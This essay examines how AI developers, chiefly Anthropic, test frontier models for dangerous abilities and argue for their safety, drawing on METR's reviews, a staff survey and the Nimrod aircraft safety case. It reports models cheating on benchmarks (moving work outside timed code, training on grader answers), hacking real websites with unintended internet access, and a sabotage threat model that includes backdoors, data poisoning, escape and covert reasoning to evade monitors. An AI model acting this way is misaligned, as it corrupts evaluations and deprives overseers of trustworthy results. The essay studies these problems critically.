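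Reporting the best of many runs is the cautious choice when a high score is the unwelcome result. Anthropic runs each of its automated tests of AI research ability 30 times and usually reports the maximum. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of 20 has a 79 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts, compared with 5 percent in a single run. A retest is also legitimate if the reason for it is unrelated to the score. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had restricted how much text some models could handle at once, so it reran the tests of Opus 4.6 and published the updated figures.

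### How the set-up changes the score

Elicitation is testers' term for getting a model to show what it can do. Much of that work goes into the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its tasks. In one test described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to speed up the low-level code that runs on AI chips. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 8 hours to make the code 200 times faster and about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. The model's best result was 190 times faster with the standard scaffold, just short of the 8-hour mark, and 427 times faster with an experimental one, well beyond the 40-hour mark.

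Anthropic published both figures and acknowledged that the gap suggested the tools were holding the model back. But a team that wants to show that its model lacks a dangerous ability has little reason to look for a better scaffold, and if it doesn't look, nobody will see the higher figure. Testers acting in good faith can also elicit a model's abilities poorly when they run out of time.

The time allowed can also affect the results of trials with people. To find out whether Opus 4.6 could help with dangerous virology, Anthropic had participants write laboratory protocols with the model's help and scored the results. The group using Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 0.52, while an earlier group using Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 0.61. Opus 4.6 may have been less helpful, or its users may have needed the extra day. The difference in time didn't affect Anthropic's decision, because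 the protocols written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, far more than the 1.8 that would have raised concern. If the average had been near 2, the missing day could have changed the outcome.

Outside testers also have limited time. Some partners who tried an early version of Mythos Preview gave it an unpublished research problem. It rediscovered four of the five main insights, which they thought would take an experienced engineer between several days and a week. It missed the fifth partly for lack of time. Anthropic rightly describes such results as a lower bound.

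### When a model passes every test

Anthropic built its automated tests of AI research ability to show that a model is below a capability threshold. The threshold in force when it released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which version 3.0 of its policy soon replaced, was the ability to do a junior remote researcher's whole job. A model that cannot train a small neural network efficiently cannot do that job, so failing the test is strong evidence that the model is below the threshold. Passing is much weaker evidence that it is above, because the job also involves long, vaguely defined projects that no automated test covers. Once a model passes nearly all the tests, they are saturated and no longer help show which side of the threshold it is on.

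Opus 4.6 passed most of the tasks in one internal suite, though on the hardest forecasting task its error was 5.86, compared with a human expert's 5.3. On a second suite it scored 0.61, just above the 0.6 that the suite's designer had judged equivalent to an entry-level researcher. It missed an easier mark for ordinary software engineering, solving an average of 21.24 out of 45 problems when it needed more than 22.5. Anthropic concluded that its automated tests of research ability were no longer useful and called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model".

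Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that if a model aces every test for an ability, the company should either presume that the model has the ability or admit that it needed better tests. Anthropic can answer the first point, since the tests covered only prerequisites and were not meant to prove the ability itself. The second is harder to answer, because a company that relies on such tests needs to know what it will do when a model passes them. Anthropic had no harder test ready, so it asked its staff instead.

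### A survey of 16 colleagues

Sixteen members of Anthropic's technical staff answered the survey. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in their own area, given three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". Its reason was that several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. The system card therefore gives the result as 0 out of 16.

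Inconsistent answers are worth following up on, but they can occur on either side. Participants' estimates of how much the model had raised their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent. If someone had reported a very large gain but said the model was unlikely to replace a junior colleague, that would have been worth asking about too. Following up on only one side shifts the result even if every conversation is neutral. Suppose 20 people split evenly, and one in five on each side misread the question and would switch after a conversation. If the surveyor talks to everyone, two people switch in each direction and the split stays at 10 to 10. If the surveyor talks only to those who said "likely", the split becomes 8 "likely" to 12 "unlikely".

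The choice of participants also matters. Anthropic's previous surveys focused on the heaviest users of its models, while this one deliberately included people from general research and maintenance roles. Anthropic points out that heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. Occasional users, however, may not know what the model can do. Both concerns are reasonable, but changing the mix between models makes the surveys hard to compare, and estimates of productivity gains were lower than before.

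Anthropic set no pass mark for the survey. It expected that a model over the threshold would get "many affirmative responses" in most or all areas of its research, and it is unclear whether five out of 16 counts as many. The answer made little difference in the short term, because the company already had the required security in place and published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, used the survey as its main support for the claim that there was a "very low" risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. The report's table of evidence states that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and leaves out their first answers, which are in the system card.

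### METR's findings

METR examined that claim with Anthropic's consent and under a confidentiality agreement, and published its findings in May 2026 as *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The review draws on material that was not public, including the survey's questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations.

The most damaging flaw was the survey's lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40 percent, the survey would still have reported 0 out of 16. Because that result fits any probability below 50 percent, it cannot support the words "very low", however many people take part. METR suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely", defined as under 1 percent, or letting people write down a percentage.

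METR also thought that the survey's wording could have nudged participants. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and its opening lines described it as one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities that a junior researcher would have "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR rated these as minor issues and saw nothing improper in telling people what a survey is for. Staff at a company about to launch a product will already know which answer is convenient, which is a reason to keep the wording neutral.

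METR also worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a follow-up conversation than on a form, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. It found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had decided that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. In METR's more accurate version, 15 people put the chance below 50 percent, some of them only after follow-up, and one did not say. METR classed the miscount as a significant issue in its original review but dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

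METR doubted that staff could judge such things accurately. In its randomised trial in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when the tools had made them 19 percent slower. Those programmers overrated the tools, so the trial gives no reason to think that Anthropic's staff underrated Opus 4.6. But METR was especially sceptical that people who had spent little time with a model could say what it would do with better tools. Participants also drew partly on experience with versions of Opus 4.6 earlier than the final one.

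METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems wrote all the code and ran and analysed all the experiments while people chose only the general direction. Even a perfect survey about replacing a junior researcher would not have closed that gap.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on outside evidence, chiefly its own tests of the model and the months Opus 4.6 had been on sale without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. The months of public use came after the release, so they could not have informed the decision to release the model. Anthropic's conclusion looks right, but in February it had much less reason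 to be confident than "0 of 16" suggests.

### What replaced the survey

Anthropic surveyed its staff again for Mythos Preview. One of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic reported these answers without questioning the participants further, which was an improvement on the previous survey. It added that it suspected the numbers would fall after a "clarifying dialogue", as they had the last time. The share of people who did not choose "unlikely" was 28 percent, compared with 31 percent for Opus 4.6, although Anthropic considered Mythos Preview a much stronger model. Surveys this small can miss a large difference.

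By then the survey mattered less, because the raised threshold required a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress. Automated tests also mattered less, because Mythos Preview had exceeded the marks for top human performance, and the company said it did not use them in its decision. It relied mainly on the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, based on conversations with employees and observation of their work. Anthropic called this judgement informed but "inherently difficult" to make legible to others.

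The company published several of the model's failures, including the 160 pointless reruns, to show the basis for that judgement. Staff had found these failures by searching internal complaints, with Claude's help, for cases that showed the model's limits. Such a search will turn up failures in any model or human researcher, so the examples explain the officer's view but do little to test it.

A new statistical measure came closer to a test. Anthropic combined the results of hundreds of benchmarks into one index of ability, plotted its best models over time and compared the recent slope with the earlier one. Depending on where it placed the break between the two periods, recent progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before. One end of that range is under a doubling and the other is far above it. Since the threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI, Anthropic offered four reasons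 for thinking that AI was not responsible:

- The researchers behind the main advances said in interviews that AI had given them no significant help.
- The slope reflected work done with earlier models, so it revealed nothing about what Mythos Preview would contribute.
- Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall rate of progress, because experiments also need computing power.
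- When the company looked into early claims that the model had made a major discovery alone, the contributions proved to be smaller or different from what people had first thought.

Anthropic conceded that the last check had a selection bias, because it had concentrated on claims in the model's favour. The February survey had the same pattern. The interviews have a similar weakness, since researchers may not be neutral about how much credit their tools deserve. The third reason depends heavily on how far extra productivity translates into progress. If progress grows with the square root of researchers' output, a fourfold gain in output exactly doubles progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take a gain about ten times as large. Under a simple power law, that estimate implies that a fourfold gain would increase progress by only about 30 percent.

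Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the fourfold figure. Its author thinks well-informed employees would put their speedup closer to 1.5 times, but still regards careful surveys of staff and managers as one of the best ways to measure it. That seems right, but the February survey was flawed because it asked for a yes or no and then corrected the yes answers. Asking staff for a number, and checking some of the answers against records of finished work, would give outsiders more evidence.

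By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the AI research section of its *System Card* (2026) had parts on the index, internal measures of acceleration and automated tasks, but none on a staff survey. Anthropic found that the model did not cross the threshold and that its research abilities were comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5, another recent model.

The August risk report added CoBench, a test that models had not saturated. Mowshowitz says it measures how often a model can find the root cause of real problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85 percent. Mythos Preview scored 54.8, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8. A score with a stated target is clearly better than an officer's impression, because readers can see the gap narrow from one report to the next.

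The distance between the 54.8 percent score and the 85 percent mark depends on which problems Anthropic included. It left out those that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, which keeps the test hard but lowers the scores. If, hypothetically, Anthropic had started with 100 problems and removed 40, a score of 54.8 percent on the remaining 60 would correspond to about 73 percent of the original 100. The 85 percent mark is meaningful only for that selection of problems, and Anthropic chose both.

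In the same report, Anthropic acknowledged that its clearest evaluations had saturated, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company saw signs of acceleration. A company trying to hide an approaching threshold would be unlikely to have published either admission.

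### Models that test models

AI companies increasingly use their own models to build, run and grade the tests of those models. Anthropic disclosed in February that its engineers had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested Opus 4.6, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. A model with bad aims could interfere with its own tests, and Anthropic warned that hurried teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand. It judged the risk small for Opus 4.6, partly because its training methods were unlikely to produce such aims and it had found no evidence of them.

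*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the second of these reasons circular because the tool used to look for the problem may itself be the problem. The criticism has force, but the reasoning is not entirely circular. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, also tested Opus 4.6, and outside tests do not depend on Anthropic's software in the same way.

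A model with no hidden aims, and so no motive for sabotage, can still be a biased judge if it prefers familiar work. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdicts of AI judges with those of people. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percent higher than human judges did, and an early version of Claude favoured itself by about 25 percent. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers thought their data too limited to establish whether the models were biased towards themselves. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models could often pick out their own text, and that training a model to recognise its writing better also made it favour that writing more. These models are old, and the size of the bias may well differ in current ones. Anthropic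 evidently takes the possibility seriously, since its tests of Opus 4.6 included one for self-preference.

A grader from the same family as the model it grades may also share that model's blind spots, even if it isn't biased toward it. Both were trained on similar data, so the grader is likely to accept the model's mistakes as correct. Adding more graders of the same kind helps little, because they are likely to accept the same mistakes.

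These risks come with a practical benefit, since models can read far more than people can. In the Opus 4.6 tests, Claude ran a comparison and found the model repeatedly breaking the rules of the code-speeding task. A person had spotted the same behaviour in Opus 4.5, but only by reading the records by hand. Mythos Preview later invented two new ways to cheat. It moved the work outside the part of the program that the test timed, and it found the grader's answers and trained on them. Anthropic's automated checks search every record of a run for signs of cheating, and people confirmed each of the top scores.

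Monitoring of everyday use works in much the same way. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and the later Opus 4.8 screen what Anthropic's models do inside the company, including models more capable than themselves. A second stage then filters out false alarms and passes the worst cases to researchers, who read about 50 a week. The filter cuts false alarms by a factor of roughly 185, but in Anthropic's trials it also discarded most of the genuine cases of two kinds of behaviour. Mowshowitz notes that the models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI.

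Anthropic has also started asking Claude to review its conclusions. The Opus 5 system card contains Claude's review of the alignment assessment, and the August risk report contains Claude's review of that report. One of Claude's criticisms of the risk report was that Anthropic had too readily dismissed the danger of training its models to do well on the measures it uses to judge them. Mowshowitz shares this criticism. Anthropic also trains Claude, so the same danger applies to Claude's reviews.

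## Safety cases written by the party seeking approval

Someone has to argue that a test result shows the system is safe enough to clear a gate, and a safety case is that argument in writing. The party seeking approval usually writes it. Because it is written down, outsiders can check it, but an author who needs a particular conclusion will tend to notice the evidence that supports it.

### From top claim to evidence

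A safety case begins with a top claim, for instance that an aircraft is acceptably safe for a given kind of operation and environment. The author keeps splitting this into narrower claims until each is small enough to support with evidence. *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, gives an example in which the claim that crews operate the aircraft safely depends partly on the claim that they are competent. Crews are competent if they are qualified, keep in practice and are regularly assessed, and their logbooks are part of the evidence that they keep in practice.

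The author must also state the context and the assumptions. The context includes which version of the aircraft the case covers and what "acceptably safe" means. Assumptions are things the argument needs but does not prove at that point. In the manual's example, the claim that flying orders deal with the hazards rests on the assumption that somebody has identified all the credible hazards, so the author must justify that assumption elsewhere in the case.

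Suppose a hospital wants to use a new pump that gives patients painkillers. A very small safety case, invented for illustration, might look like this:

- **Top claim:** the pump is acceptably safe for adult patients on a general ward.
- **Claim 1:** nurses can set the dose correctly. *Evidence:* every nurse on the ward passed a practical test.
- **Claim 2:** a nurse will notice if the pump stops. *Evidence:* the alarm was audible at the nurses' station in 50 trials out of 50. *Assumption:* somebody is always at the station, as the ward's rota requires.
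- **Claim 3:** the pump gives a dangerous overdose less than once in 100,000 hours. *Evidence:* the ward used it for 2,000 hours without an overdose.

The weak inference is in claim 3. If overdoses happen at random at a rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in 2,000 hours is e^(−2000*r*). A pump that overdosed once every 2,000 hours on average, 50 times the claimed maximum rate, would still have a 37 percent chance of completing the trial without one. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the trial gives 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below 3 in 2,000 hours, or one in 667 hours. Supporting the claim with the same confidence would take about 300,000 hours without an overdose. The evidence is genuine and the claim may be true, so a reader who only checks that each claim has evidence will miss the fault.

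### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the later inquiry, described its last minutes in a speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). Within 90 seconds of the end of refuelling, the crew received a fire warning and a smoke warning. They turned towards Kandahar airfield, but six minutes after the first warning a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. The fire had started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach.

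Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped in through joints and seals. Inside, it met a duct carrying very hot air from the engines. The makers had fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The military manual says it is at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft broke. Good maintenance could not have prevented an accident in which nothing broke, so somebody had to find the hazard by studying the design, and the safety case was the best opportunity to do so.

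Haddon-Cave published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), and Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces its executive summary. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

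The military manual lists several statements in the finished case that were wrong:

| Statement in the safety case | The aircraft in service |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines were starting | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places, and some ducting had none |
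| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight by 2006 |

If one leak in a million hours was the rate for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required more than 3,400 Nimrods flying continuously. A mechanic could have corrected the figure at once. But the people who flew and maintained the fleet took no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed, as Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

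BAE's safety case reports were rushed and full of errors. BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation that somebody do more work. The fire hazard at the duct, H73, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. BAE responded to the review by saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Uncertainty about the cause would not excuse the errors and unfinished work in the reports.

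The Ministry's project team, the customer, could have discovered the open hazards by reading the reports it had bought. It had put a relatively junior person in charge without enough supervision, and it accepted the reports during a slide presentation without reading them carefully or checking them. In the third phase the team had to judge the outstanding hazards itself, and it classed H73 as "Tolerable". It could not blame BAE for that decision, because it knew by then that the hazard was outstanding.

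QinetiQ failed as the independent adviser. It never clarified what its role involved, sent a poorly briefed person to the critical handover meeting and signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports. Three organisations had therefore handled the case without checking it three times. If three reviewers each independently catch half of all serious errors, one error in eight gets past them all, but if the second and third assume that the first has done the checking, half get through.

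Haddon-Cave attributed all three failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believe this will treat a safety case as writing down what everyone already knows, which is what he meant by a paperwork exercise. In his 2017 speech, he said such exercises had become common in the military. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft produced enormous documents, partly to justify their invoices, and auditors checked compliance with the process, not whether the argument was right. The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The aircraft had carried permanent refuelling equipment for only about half that time, and in November 2004, before the case was finished, a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod.

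### Leveson's objection

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines a safety case narrowly as an argument for why a system is safe. She argues that writing one makes even a careful person prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and overlook evidence against it. She thinks safety engineers should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe. In a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), she added that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect.

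In the Nimrod case, the two tasks would have led to different enquiries. An engineer who has to show that the fire risk is under control can stop on reading that the area has a suppression system. One who has to work out how a fire could start there must look for fuel and a source of heat, and will ask where spilled fuel goes and whether the duct is hot in flight. Crews already knew that fuel could escape during refuelling and get back into the fuselage further aft.

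The bias can also affect the people who read a safety case. Andrew Rae, another participant in the discussion, took Leveson to mean that a safety case draws the regulator into the mindset of the people presenting it, when the regulator ought to act as their adversary. Leveson thought a prescribed process avoids this, because nobody has to select what the regulator sees. Peter Ladkin asked why, if the bias is so serious, it does not cripple the American system for civil aircraft. In that system, the regulator authorises engineers, many of them employed by the manufacturers, to approve designs on its behalf. Part of the answer may be that these engineers check designs against detailed rules, which leave them less room for convenient judgements. That would support Leveson's position.

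Another message on the same list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), is willing to accept that safety cases might lead to more false conclusions than prescribed measures do, at least in the American oil industry, but doubts that confirmation bias in its original sense is the reason. The Nimrod case supports some caution about that explanation. Bias may explain why people thought the aircraft was safe anyway, but not why BAE deliberately kept quiet about unfinished work.

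### How often reviewers catch errors

Most of the evidence on errors in real safety cases comes from professional reviewers. According to the military manual, Britain's Health and Safety Executive has found bare assertions in place of reasoning, unstated assumptions, unidentified major hazards, and poor treatment of software and human behaviour. Those findings show that the faults occur but not how often, and they leave out any errors the reviewers missed.

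Researchers have catalogued common fallacies in safety arguments and designed procedures for finding them. But Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, found little serious research into whether safety cases improve safety more than other uses of the same money and effort. The main study of their effectiveness relied on interviews and published literature, and the literature included very little systematic measurement. All three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence for it. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry but reject some other criticisms, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) states that researchers have shown that an unbiased case is extremely difficult or even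 impossible to produce. The evidence Habli and colleagues describe does not seem to support such a strong conclusion.

A regulator could estimate how many errors reviewers miss by having two of them read the same case without conferring. Suppose the first finds 10 errors, the second finds 8, and 4 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer has found 40 percent of the first one's errors. If that is also the second reviewer's success rate overall, the 8 errors are 40 percent of a total of 20. Together the two have found 14, so 6 remain. The number remaining is probably higher than this estimate, because both reviewers will tend to find the same easy errors.

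### Making someone argue against the case

One reply to Leveson is to put the opposing argument into the safety case. A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step from the evidence to the claim. The author has to answer it, change the claim or leave it visible as a remaining doubt. In the pump example, a defeater to claim 3 would be that 2,000 hours are too few to establish such a low rate. The hospital could then collect records from other wards that use the pump in the same way, or admit that it has shown only a rate below one in 667 hours. An author who also chooses the defeaters can easily list only those that have good answers, so somebody else should write at least some of them.

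Another remedy is to appoint an assessor with a duty to challenge the case. Tim Kelly, who helped develop the modern form of the safety case at York, warned that a case needs one person with the skill to build it and another with the skill to criticise it, and that the critic is often missing. The military manual now calls for independent assurance from someone free of undue commercial pressure or pressure from peers and superiors, but those responsible for the case choose that person. QinetiQ's performance suggests that the duty should be specific. For example, the assessor could be required to read the whole case, submit written objections and withhold a signature until the author has answered them.

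A regulator that can reject the case has more power than an adviser. British nuclear sites must produce safety cases and review them periodically as a condition of their licences, and the regulator assesses them, according to guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Since the Nimrod review, a Military Aviation Authority has reviewed and formally accepted the cases for British military aircraft. The most favourable evidence comes from North Sea oil. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, credits the safety-case regime there with ending a series of major accidents. But other things also changed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, including the regulator, so a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the written cases. The change in the regulator matters because some critics hold that the value of safety cases depends on the regulatory culture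 around them, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018).

Prescriptive rules can also turn into box-ticking. Zotov describes an offshore regulation that looked sensible but was counter-productive, because crews would have done better to concentrate the available water where it mattered. Haddon-Cave warns of false comfort in compliance, but still considers safety cases invaluable if people use them to think. Regulations introduced in 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft, but did not make the Nimrod safety case, then under way, a good one. Leveson is right that a fixed procedure leaves less room for selecting evidence, but somebody must first know which procedure is adequate. That knowledge exists for many aircraft parts but hardly at all for the most capable AI models, so their developers have to rely more on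 argument.

### The sabotage argument for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 has much the same structure as a safety case. Sabotage here means actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The top claim, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) summarises it, is that the risk is "very low but not negligible". Anthropic divides the risk into eight pathways. A model might do deliberately poor work on safety research, sabotage particular safety projects, hide backdoors in code, poison the training data of later models, escape from the company's control, run without permission inside the company, sabotage research at other AI developers or corrupt decisions in governments. Anthropic argues that each pathway adds little risk and supports this with four general claims:

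1. Its current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own.
2. Its alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations that look for such goals, found no evidence of them.
3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.
4. The model's limited ability to reason covertly and carry out complex long-term plans makes ambitious harm very difficult under the existing security and monitoring.

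METR read an unredacted version and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. It agreed with the overall conclusion but was uncertain about the third claim and found significant problems in the reasoning for the third and fourth. Doubt about the third claim also weakens the second, because finding no sign of bad goals is reassuring only if the tests would have revealed them. As an invented example, suppose the chance of dangerous goals was 2 percent before the tests and a harmless model always passes. A pass lowers that chance to 0.2 percent if the tests catch 90 percent of dangerous models, but only to 1.4 percent if they catch 30 percent.

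METR had two reasons to think the tests might miss something. Many tests used artificial scenarios, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic had not studied in depth how often Opus 4.6 recognised tests or how this affected its behaviour. METR also knew of bad behaviour that the assessment had not caught. It had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although the set-ups and detection methods differed. Such cheating was far less serious than a hidden plan, but it suggested that the assessment might have missed other faults. METR marked down the reasoning for three of the eight pathways because of how much it relied on the assessment.

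METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The company relied mainly on its small staff survey and made few predictions that a test could prove wrong. One of its inferences resembles claim 3 in the pump example. Anthropic had measured the model's covert reasoning in mathematics and argued that the result should apply more widely, because mathematics should be among the subjects that benefit most from covert reasoning. METR thought this unlikely. A model deciding whether to cheat benefits from hiding its reasoning because it can then collect the reward without alerting a monitor.

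Access to Anthropic's staff also changed METR's view of the evidence. Anthropic told METR privately that the company's experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had faults, and that the model was probably less capable than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments. METR was also more confident in the overall conclusion because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

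Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's criticisms, and METR then reviewed the new version. In the first review, also titled *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found a significant problem with the first claim. Anthropic had assumed that bad goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but earlier stages of training might also produce them. METR dropped this objection in its second review, along with another significant one and six minor ones. The two reviews are a rare public record of an outsider finding faults in a safety case and its author responding. METR recommends reading the first review because it covers the report as METR originally received it. A reader who saw only the revised report would not know how many of its steps METR had questioned.

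### Describing risk instead of arguing that a bar is met

Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic describes the risk in regular reports instead of arguing that it has met a fixed standard, partly to relieve the pressure on its assessors. Haddon-Cave recommended something similar in 2009. He wanted the military to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that authors would concentrate on managing risk and stop assuming safety. He also agreed with Kelly and John McDermid, Kelly's colleague at York, that an author should argue that the risks are under control, and point out where they are not, instead of arguing that the system is safe. Freeing the author from having to reach a reassuring conclusion partly answers Leveson's objection.

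A new name and purpose will not remove the bias by themselves. Anthropic already called its Opus 4.6 document a risk report, and METR still thought it made the staff survey sound more reassuring than it was. Describing the risk also won't lead anyone to stop work unless somebody has decided how much risk is too much, and "very low but not negligible" does not set that limit. METR pointed out that Anthropic had never specified, even roughly, what kind or frequency of misaligned behaviour would be incompatible with its belief that the model had no dangerous goals. If Anthropic wrote that down before testing its next model, readers could see whether an unwelcome result had changed its estimate of the risk, though they would still need to know what level of risk would make the company stop.

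## Who signs off and whom they answer to

The person who reads a risk report and decides whether work stops is more or less free to withhold approval depending on who appoints them, who sets their pay and who can overrule them. AI companies have published parts of their decision chains. American aviation has let company employees approve designs on the regulator's behalf for decades, and investigators examined how that worked in practice after two crashes.

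### From assessment to decision at three AI companies

The table draws on Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* and the company's later changes to it, OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind's February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment | Staff, in reports on capabilities and safeguards, and since 2026 in regular risk reports | Staff, in a report on capabilities and, above a threshold, another on safeguards | Staff, in a response plan and a safety case |
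| Who may object | Colleagues and experts who comment; any employee who suspects a breach | The Safety Advisory Group; any employee who suspects a breach | No separate role named |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designee | A corporate body such as the AGI Safety Council |
| Who is told | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Government authorities, in some serious cases |
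| Who can reverse the decision | The board, through its general authority | The committee or the board | Senior management, through its general authority |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. After reading the capabilities report, it can find that a model is above or below a threshold, or ask for deeper tests. If the model is above the threshold, the group also judges the safeguards and may recommend deployment, more testing or different conditions. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", so leadership may decide without it. This prevents advisers from blocking a launch by never finishing their review, but it also allows a launch before they have given any advice.

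OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. For deployment decisions, it refers readers to the same appendix of the older framework, and OpenAI (2026) still calls that older framework the foundation of its approach. The newer document does add a useful requirement that OpenAI record why it considers a model's risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that reasoning.

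The larger change came in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by its non-profit foundation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists several commitments that the state attorney general secured before agreeing not to object. The Safety and Security Committee stays within the foundation and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the business's board meetings but may not join that board. On safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The critical campaign Not For Private Gain said in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the outcome still contradicted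 OpenAI's charitable purpose but substantially improved on the original plan.

The two boards are only partly separate. Bret Taylor chairs both, and the agreement required only two foundation directors, including Kolter, to stay off the business's board within a year. A release approved by the chief executive also goes ahead unless the committee acts to stop it. In the Fedora project, the release waits until every group approves it. Requiring consent means that reviewers who are too busy to look will delay a release instead of letting it through by default.

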